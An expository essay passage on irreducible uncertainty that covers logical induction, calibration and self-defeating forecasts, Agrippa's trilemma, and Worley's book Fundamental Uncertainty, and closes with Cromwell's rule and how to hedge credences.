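Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this digit to show that ordinary probability theory cannot represent such a state. If one claim implies another, a coherent reasoner must be at least as confident in the second as in the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every claim implies every mathematical truth. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation, a standard no real person or computer can meet.

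Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with one that a computer can meet. They treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A program slowly proves theorems, and traders buy and sell shares in the meantime. The prices pass if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy, and can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits. ("Reasonably fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

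Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share in each and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, making an average profit of 10 cents a share indefinitely. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits better.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion and prove that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns many patterns in mathematics long before the theorem-proving program confirms them. But they call the algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so a probability it gives on any particular day could still be far off.

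Some mathematical facts may never be known. Every known method of finding the 10^100th digit of pi needs far more steps than any physical computer could carry out. Unless someone discovers a much faster method, the best available credence that the digit is a 7 will stay at 10%.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. The theorem applies to any consistent set that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list. For the usual sets of axioms, one such statement is that the axioms are consistent.

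This limit applies only to statements that a given set of axioms leaves open. A stronger set can settle such a statement, though it will leave other statements open. The limit doesn't affect the digits of pi, since a finite calculation settles each one. It doesn't show that any particular unsolved problem is unprovable, and it gives no reason to hedge about chemistry or tomorrow's weather. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm handles open statements sensibly, because if its axioms never settle a statement, the probability it assigns stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.

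**A question that a proof settled.** The standard way to multiply two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ steps. Over several decades, mathematicians found methods that brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. OpenAI's November paper adds the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. For tables with 10,000 rows, $n^{2.25}$ is ten times $n^2$.

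The exponent had always been 9/4, but no one could have found it by experiment. Reasoning alone removed the uncertainty. The experts had expected a different answer, but one wrong answer doesn't show that they were overconfident.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Further calculation doesn't help when the outcome depends on the forecast. Oakes's 1985 proof that no coherent prior is immune to miscalibration uses this kind of dependence. In the simplest version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) attributes this version to Oakes.

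Suppose it always rains when the forecast is below 50% and never rains when the forecast is 50% or more. If a forecaster alternates between 40% and 60%, it rains on every 40% day and on none of the 60% days. The average forecast is 50% and it rains half the time, so the overall record looks perfect. But the forecasts are 60 points too low on the 40% days and 60 points too high on the 60% days. Any other choice of forecasts would still be wrong by at least 50 points each day. If the forecasts continue forever, at least one of the two groups of days, those with forecasts below 50% and those with forecasts of 50% or more, keeps growing. The errors within that group never average out because they are all in the same direction.

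Knowing the rule removes the forecaster's uncertainty but doesn't help them announce a calibrated number. A forecaster who knows the rule and announces 30% can be privately certain of rain. The problem extends to private belief only if the weather somehow responds to the forecaster's actual credence.

Oakes's own example allows a smaller error. If the forecast is $x$, it rains with probability $x+\tfrac12$ when $x$ is at most one half, and $1-x$ otherwise. The forecast never equals the true chance, but a forecaster who always says 50.1% is off by only 0.2 percentage points.

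Dawid published a different proof of the same impossibility alongside Oakes's paper, but he didn't think such sequences should worry forecasters much. Mark Schervish had pointed out that uncountably many sequences defeat every computable forecasting method at once. Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives those sequences a total probability of zero, so in that sense they are rare. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, answers that they are typical in the topological sense described earlier. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves similar results for other ways of predicting sequences and shows that no method is at least as good as every other in all cases.

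Neither way of counting sequences shows how often forecasters fail in practice. Rain doesn't respond to forecasts, but traffic does, since drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam. Even so, drivers don't all change their minds at exactly 50%. Suppose that a forecast of $x$ makes the true chance of a jam $0.9-0.6x$. A forecast of about 56% then makes the true chance about 56%, so it is correct even though drivers react to it. Whenever the chance changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast stays correct after people react. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this point about public economic forecasts in 1954.

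### How randomising helps

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. The opponent can defeat a forecaster who can't randomise, as in the rain example, but a forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, even under the below-50% rule.

The opponent may know how the forecaster will randomise, but must fix the weather before the forecaster draws the number. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The opponent can't make it rain on just the 49% days, so the share of rainy days will be about the same for both forecasts. If that share is about half, both forecasts are nearly right. If it is higher, the forecaster moves to higher numbers.

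*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sketches a general proof. If the opponent had to reveal a plan, including any randomising, before the forecaster chose one, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted number and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, going second gives no advantage when both sides can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a strategy that works without knowing the opponent's plan. This strategy needs very little randomness. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster chooses randomly between two nearly equal forecasts, so only the last digit is hidden from the opponent.

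The method fails if the outcome can depend on the number actually drawn, as it can when a traffic app publishes a forecast before people leave home. V'yugin also proved that if the forecasts keep a fixed minimum spacing, an opponent can keep the calibration error at or above a quarter of that spacing. With whole percentages, that minimum error is only a quarter of a percentage point.

The original impossibility result also depends on a strict definition of calibration. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) warns that small changes to the definition can change the result. If it rains only on days when the forecast is below 50%, a forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% is badly calibrated when we judge the two numbers separately. If we treat them as practically the same forecast, it rains on half of those days, so the forecaster is calibrated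 without randomising.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs to know nothing about the weather, so a good calibration record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything either.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple way to match the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 0% on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. The forecasts add up to the number of wet days before the current day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within one percentage point of the observed frequency. But if wet and dry days alternate, every forecast from the second day on is completely wrong.

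Calibration is even easier to fake with ranges. Someone whose ranges must contain the truth 90% of the time can give a range that covers every possible value nine times out of ten, and one that cannot contain the truth the tenth time. Perdomo and Recht describe a procedure of this kind that meets its target without looking at the data.

Stricter tests don't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers tests that compare forecasts with outcomes, give a verdict after a finite time, and reliably pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows any such test can also produce forecasts that will pass it, whatever the outcomes. The proof again uses a minimax theorem.

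The result applies when a test judges one forecaster alone, with no assumptions about the world and no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Foster and Vohra review what happens when those conditions change. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. Foster and Vohra think an efficient way to do that is unlikely to exist, so faking knowledge can take much more computation than checking for it. A test that compares two forecasters can also show which one knows the true probabilities, if one of them does.

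Comparison with the Brier score is the most practical of these, because the score also rewards resolution, which a forecaster can't guarantee with a trick. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% for each rainy day and 0% for each dry day scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, though both are perfectly calibrated.

Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a suitable measure of calibration error equals how much worse a person does by trusting the forecasts than they would have done with the best rule based only on those forecasts. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 30% or higher, because at that point the benefit outweighs the bother. If the forecasts are calibrated, then in hindsight no other cut-off would have served them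 better, though forecasts from someone who knew more might have served them much better.

### Reasoners inside the world

A weather forecaster can mostly leave themselves out of the forecast, but a complete model of the world would have to include the reasoner who builds it.

A computer with $N$ bits of memory needs all $N$ to fully describe the memory's contents, which leaves no room to describe anything else. Its surroundings are much larger than the memory, and if they can be in more than $2^N$ states, some of those states must leave the same record in the memory, so the computer can't tell them apart. In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved a general result of this kind, that no observer can distinguish all possible states of a system that contains the observer.

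The argument rules out a complete model but doesn't determine what the model must leave out. Some self-description is possible, since a short program can print its own code. Regularities also save space: "a million coins, all heads" takes far less memory than a million separate results. A reasoner can often leave out details that don't matter, such as the position of each air molecule in the room. More memory also helps. An outside observer could describe the reasoner completely, but would face the same problem in describing the larger world that includes them both.

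The below-50% rule can also apply when people predict their own behaviour. Someone determined to order tea if and only if they think they are less than 50% likely to do so can't hold any correct credence about their order. A similar puzzle arises in Garrabrant and colleagues' market with the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share in it is worth a dollar, but at a higher price the share is worth nothing. Their algorithm's price approaches 50 cents. The market's rules require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

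### Uncertainty without a number

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* that most uncertainty can't be quantified. His example is a forecast of a 95% chance of economic growth between 0% and 7%. That 95% depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and no further calculation can measure how doubtful those decisions are. Recht remarks that a good engineer would just double the error bars. He thinks people mostly want to know how to recover if the forecast is wrong, and that a description of everything that might go wrong would prepare them better than a range.

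A Bayesian can reply that people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one. If someone would pay £20, but not £30, for a ticket worth £100 if the economy shrinks, they are treating the chance that it shrinks as between 20% and 30%. Someone who doubles a model's error bars is also making a numerical judgement that the true spread may be about twice what the model implies.

Bayesians can also include doubt about the model. Suppose an economist has 80% confidence in the model behind the growth forecast, and thinks that if the model is wrong, the 95% range has only a 50% chance of containing the truth. The overall chance is then $0.8\times95\%+0.2\times50\%=86\%$. Recht could answer that the 80% and the 50% are two more guesses. The 50% is especially awkward, because "the model is wrong in some way I haven't thought of" doesn't predict anything in particular, so we can't use Bayes'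 rule to update its probability when new evidence arrives.

The Good Judgment Project's results count against the strongest form of Recht's claim. Whether Greece would leave the euro was a unique political question with no accepted model, yet across hundreds of such questions the forecasters' confidence was within about 3 points of their accuracy. Probabilities can evidently be informative even when nobody can derive them. But the forecasters were answering questions that someone had already written down, and they could not have given a probability to an event that nobody had thought of. A plan for recovering from surprises is useful for those events.

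Each source of uncertainty has its own remedy, and each remedy leaves something behind:

| Source | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Measuring the causes, if there are any | For quantum events, all of it until the outcome |
| Ignorance of a settled fact | Looking, asking or collecting data | Facts that left no trace anyone can observe |
| Too simple a model | A richer model or additional measurements | Variation that no available measurement predicts |
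| Chaos | More precise knowledge of the starting state | Details beyond a horizon that recedes slowly, if at all |
| Unfinished calculation | More computing time, a faster method or a proof | Answers that would take too long to compute |
| Gaps in a set of axioms | Stronger axioms | Other statements that the stronger axioms leave open |
| Outcomes that respond to the forecast | A forecast that allows for the response, or a random draw made after the outcome is fixed | Sudden responses to a forecast that is already public |
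| A reasoner's place inside the world | More memory or a simpler description | Details that the model has to leave out |
| Possibilities nobody has thought of | A wider search for what could go wrong | Surprises, which call for a plan to recover |

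## Whether every belief rests on a standard that cannot be proved

Every method of removing uncertainty relies on some standard for telling truth from error. A blood test can settle a diagnosis only if the test is accurate, and a proof can settle a theorem only if its axioms and reasoning are sound. Sceptics have argued since antiquity that nobody can prove such a standard without assuming something unproved. If they are right, some doubt remains about every belief, however much evidence or computation we have.

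### The argument, premise by premise

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, uses a pile of apples to explain the difficulty. We can sort the good apples from the bad because we already know how good ones look, feel and taste. We need a similar test to sort true beliefs from false ones, and we need to know that it works. The natural way to check the test is to see whether it picks out true beliefs, but we can do that only if we already know which beliefs are true.

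The full argument runs as follows:

1. To know that a belief is true, we must first know that the standard behind it is reliable.
2. To know that a standard is reliable, we must first know that some of the beliefs it approves are true.
3. Our reasons for any belief therefore go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at something unproved.
4. None of these can put a belief beyond doubt.
5. So no belief is beyond doubt.

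The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus described the circle between beliefs and standards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, philosophers then largely lost interest in the problem until Montaigne revived it in the late 1500s. The choice between a regress, a circle and an unproved starting point is called Agrippa's trilemma, after another ancient sceptic. Echeverri's *Skepticism* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that the trilemma assumes that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs.

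The trilemma, as Abram Demski explains it in a comment on Gordon Seidoh Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), is that no structure of beliefs can avoid circles, infinite chains and unsupported beliefs all at once. A finite mind cannot hold an infinite chain, so people are left with circles or unproved starting points. If someone has a thousand beliefs and each rests on another, tracing the reasons must lead back to an earlier belief within a thousand steps.

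In 1739, David Hume found a similar circle in predictions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, which assumes that things we haven't observed will resemble those we have. Logic can't prove this assumption, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because using the past to predict the future already relies on the assumption. Likewise, a forecaster's record is a reason to trust the next forecast only if the future resembles the past.

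### Starting from cases

Chisholm divides the possible replies into three. "Methodists" start with a standard and use it to decide what they know. "Particularists" start with things they know and work out standards from those. Sceptics say that neither can get started.

Chisholm's example of a methodist is John Locke, who held that a credible belief must come from sense experience but never explained how he had arrived at that rule. Hume applied the rule strictly and was left with little more than his own present sensations. Chisholm prefers the approach of G. E. Moore, who would hold up a hand, say that he knew it was a hand, and reject any philosophical theory that implied otherwise. From many such cases we can work out rules, such as trusting our senses unless we have a reason to doubt them on a particular occasion, like having been drugged.

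If particularists are right, we can know some things before we have a standard, and the argument's opening premise is false. But Chisholm admits that the other two camps will object to this starting point, and concludes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". He adds that sceptics also beg the question, since they assume that neither particular beliefs nor standards can come first. He argues for particularism on the grounds that we do know many things, but critics such as Robert Amico complain that sceptics dispute exactly this.

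A fanatic also has cases that seem beyond question, so the choice of cases matters. Some philosophers therefore adjust their initial judgements and their standards to fit each other until they form a coherent whole. People improve at many things this way, including forecasting, but the reasoning is circular. Philosophers disagree about how many replies to the problem exist. Chisholm counted three, there may be at least eleven according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Pickavance (2011) allows only two solutions in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*.

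### Knowing without proof of reliability

Reliabilists reject the same premise for a different reason. They hold that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. A small child who sees a cup on the table knows it is there without having studied eyesight.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a difficulty that Jonathan Vogel raised for this view. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has never checked it. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge has been right every time and infers that it is reliable. Each step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne knows her gauge is reliable, although her only evidence about the tank came from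 the gauge itself.

A broken gauge would also have agreed with itself every time, so her record is equally probable whether or not the gauge works. By Bayes' rule, the record should leave her credence in the gauge unchanged. A dipstick would provide real evidence, because its readings could disagree with the gauge's.

Some self-checks do provide evidence. Alvin Goldman suggests that if our eyesight failed at random, it would produce a mass of inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone looks ten times to see whether a light is on. If each look were no better than a coin toss, all ten would agree only once in 512 tries, so agreement is good evidence against random failure, but not against an error that is the same every time. The same limitation applies when a language model judges an answer by how consistently it gives that answer.

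Reliabilism therefore defends the claim that we can have knowledge, but gives us no way to recognise when we do. William Alston thought circular arguments could in principle justify trust in the senses, but he conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could likewise say that if the ball is reliable, its own record can show that it is.

Formal logic has an exact counterpart to this problem. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. If it could, it could also prove that 1 = 2. Demski argues that the obstacle largely disappears for a reasoner who accepts high probability instead of proof, because no corresponding theorem holds for probabilities.

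### Whether unproved means doubtful

The step from "unproved" to "open to doubt" also needs a defence. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some of our assumptions to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. Someone who suspects that a thermometer is wrong checks it against another one without questioning whether they can read numbers. If they doubted everything at once, they would have no way to investigate anything.

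Crispin Wright concludes that we are entitled to trust our basic sources of belief without evidence, because all inquiry would stop if we refused. Duncan Pritchard replies that this shows only that trusting them is practical, which a sceptic can accept, and not that they are reliable.

Still, the trilemma shows at most that our beliefs fall short of complete certainty. It gives no reason to doubt any particular belief, so a sceptic who thinks a belief is shaky enough to deserve a warning has to supply one. Some beliefs may even be completely certain. Mitchell Porter points out in *Questions for the reader (and writer) of "Fundamental Uncertainty"* that we can doubt whether the world is as it appears, but it is much harder to doubt that the appearances are appearing.

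### Worley's version

Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* applies the argument to testable beliefs, which aim to predict and explain what we observe. We can trust such beliefs only by making assumptions that we can't fully verify. We choose the assumptions that help us achieve our goals, and those goals derive from our evolved drives to survive and reproduce, so what we take to be true depends on what we care about. On this view, people often manage uncertainty well enough to do science and engineering, but they never remove it.

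Worley argues that the choice of a prior is not arbitrary, because people choose priors that are useful to them. Bayesians often call the choice arbitrary, since Bayes' rule covers how to update a prior but not which one to start with. People with different concerns may reasonably choose different priors, but their concerns are not arbitrary either.

This correction is fair, since a choice can have good reasons even if Bayes' rule doesn't dictate it. But good reasons don't make a prior accurate. Ben, the doctor, expected a new treatment to work because a similar one had. His prior wasn't arbitrary, but it would still have misled him badly if the true success rate was 30%. Usefulness also can't serve as a final standard, because we learn what is useful from experience. If we expect an assumption to stay useful because it has been useful so far, we are relying on the principle that Hume said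 we can't prove.

Worley's claim that truth depends on care has met more resistance. In *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, a 2026 review of the book, Stanislav Krym accepts that our concerns determine which parts of the world we study in detail, but not that they determine what is true there. A reviewer who writes as TAG similarly argues in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026) that if truth means correspondence with reality, it is hard to show that truth depends on what anyone wants.

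One of Worley's examples supports the reviewers. The thermometer in an electric kettle is useful because its signal switches the kettle off when the water boils. The thermometer is there because somebody wants tea, but that wish does not determine whether the water has reached 100 degrees. An error can even be useful, since a hiker may live longer by treating every rustle in the grass as a snake, although nearly all of them are wind.

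### How much uncertainty is left

Krym argues that shared evidence usually overwhelms differences between priors, as it did for Ana and Ben after a thousand patients. An ideal reasoner is left with a handful of unlikely possibilities, such as that its prior was wildly biased, that the axioms of mathematics are inconsistent, or that we live in a simulation. A sceptic would ask by what standard these are unlikely, and Krym can answer only by relying on some of the assumptions in dispute.

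TAG replies to arguments of this kind that real people may run out of evidence before they agree and, as Krym also points out, may never think of the right hypothesis at all. This is a much more pressing problem than the trilemma for people and machines with limited time.

TAG also objects that some beliefs are much more uncertain than others. We can often be confident that a method works without knowing why, since several theories may pass the same tests. Ethical questions are even harder to settle. The trilemma can't explain these differences because it applies to all these beliefs equally.

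On Hume's problem, TAG suggests that circular support for induction is less harmful than circular logic. "P, therefore P" would prove anything, whereas induction starts from evidence. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the opposite rule, a gambler's expectation that patterns will break, also starts from evidence. The gambler could argue that the rule has failed every time so far and is therefore due to succeed. Both rules support themselves, so choosing between them requires some other reason.

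TAG calls strong scepticism self-defeating because it would undermine itself along with everything else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sceptic in the tradition of Sextus can suspend judgement about everything, including whether suspending judgement is right, without formal contradiction. Such a sceptic isn't refuted, but also asserts nothing that others need to accept.

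### When doubt becomes an excuse

If our standards might be wrong, our judgement that a particular doubt is impossible to remove might be wrong too. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. He wrongly assumed that no future method could do what the methods he knew could not. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to read a star's composition from its light.

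Critics of Worley's thesis use this kind of reasoning to argue that we can never know we have reached irreducible uncertainty. They also worry that calling uncertainty irreducible gives people an excuse to stop inquiring. Two officials who disagree about whether a job-training scheme works could say they start from different assumptions and end the discussion, when a trial might settle the matter. Even disputes about values often involve predictions about what will happen if people act on them.

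The objection counts against applying the thesis to particular disputes, but it does not refute the general thesis, because we can think that some of our doubts are permanent without being sure which. Worley has largely accepted the practical point, writing that awareness of fundamental uncertainty protects people from false certainty but rarely affects decisions, and is dangerous if it stops them from thinking.

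### The rule against 0 and 1

Demski observes that Bayesians needn't worry about the conclusion that nothing is certain, because they can work with probabilities short of certainty. For credences, the conclusion amounts to the rule that only logical truths should have a credence of 1 and only contradictions a credence of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

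The best argument for the rule doesn't depend on the trilemma. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})} .$$

Suppose someone gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance, then sees 20 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds double 20 times, which multiplies them by about a million, so the claim is now about as likely as not. No amount of evidence of this kind, for or against the claim, could have changed a starting credence of 0 or 1.

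The rule against probabilities of zero and one has exceptions. A prior over a continuous range must give almost every exact value a probability of zero. Standard Bayesian updating also breaks the rule, because it treats observations as certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative for uncertain observations. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease if a test is positive and 10% if it is negative, but the printout is smudged and the doctor is only 95% sure that it reads "positive". The doctor's credence that the patient has the disease should be $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.1$, or 76.5%.

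Exempting logical truths makes sense for an ideal reasoner, but not for a person who may have made a mistake in the calculation or hasn't done it, as with the distant digits of pi.

### Doubt about one's own credence

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally plausible that the evidence supports a 70% or a 90% chance of rain. The forecaster should state the average, 80%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for any stated number depends only on the overall chance of rain, so being unsure about the 80% is not a reason to move it towards 50%.

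The doubt should affect how much later evidence changes the probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. After three heads in a row, credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50% for the fair coin, but 80% for the unknown coin with Ana's flat prior. It can therefore help to tell a listener both a probability and how easily new evidence would change it.

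Doubt about one's credence does change the number when it points mostly in one direction, as it did for the economist who doubted the growth model. If $c$ is the credence that a method gives, $d$ the chance that the method is faulty, and $r$ the chance that the claim is true in that case, the overall credence is

$$(1-d)\,c+d\,r .$$

With $d=1\%$ and $r=50\%$, a credence of 80% falls only to 79.7%. A credence of 99.9% falls to 99.4%, which makes the chance of error six times as large. When a credence is close to 0% or 100%, the risk of a mistake in the reasoning can easily exceed the chance of error that the reasoning implies.

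Setting $r$ at 50% every time would be a mistake. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with a single winner, and each allows a 1% chance of having miscalculated the odds. If they all set $r$ at 50%, each would give their own ticket about a 0.5% chance of winning, and together they would expect about 5,000 winners. They should instead set $r$ using everything else they know about lotteries, which they would still know if their calculation were wrong.

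In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that we should correct each judgement for our own fallibility, then correct the correction, and so on until no confidence remained. But if each correction is half the size of the one before, they add up to less than twice the first, which may leave much of our confidence intact. We may also find on a further check that an earlier correction was too large.

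### Why the argument can't set a hedge

The trilemma shows at most that $d$, the chance that our standards are faulty, is above zero. It is consistent with a $d$ of one in a billion or 30%, and it doesn't constrain $r$. If a claim seems 99% likely and $r$ is 50%, a $d$ of one in a billion leaves the credence at 99%, while a $d$ of 30% lowers it to about 84%.

A speaker has to estimate $d$ from ordinary evidence, such as how often similar calculations have turned out wrong, or whether someone is using an instrument outside the conditions its makers tested. A good calibration record already includes every detected error that came from a faulty standard. Suppose 90% of a forecaster's "90%" claims have come true. A further deduction for fundamental uncertainty, with $d$ at 10% and $r$ at 50%, would lower the stated figure to 86% and make the forecaster underconfident by 4 points.

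A record can't capture errors that nobody could ever detect, or rule out that nature will change tomorrow. But those possibilities apply equally to the claim that the sun will rise and the claim that a particular medicine is safe, so they give no reason to hedge one more than the other. A chatbot could truthfully end every answer with "nothing is certain", but its users still wouldn't know which answers to check.
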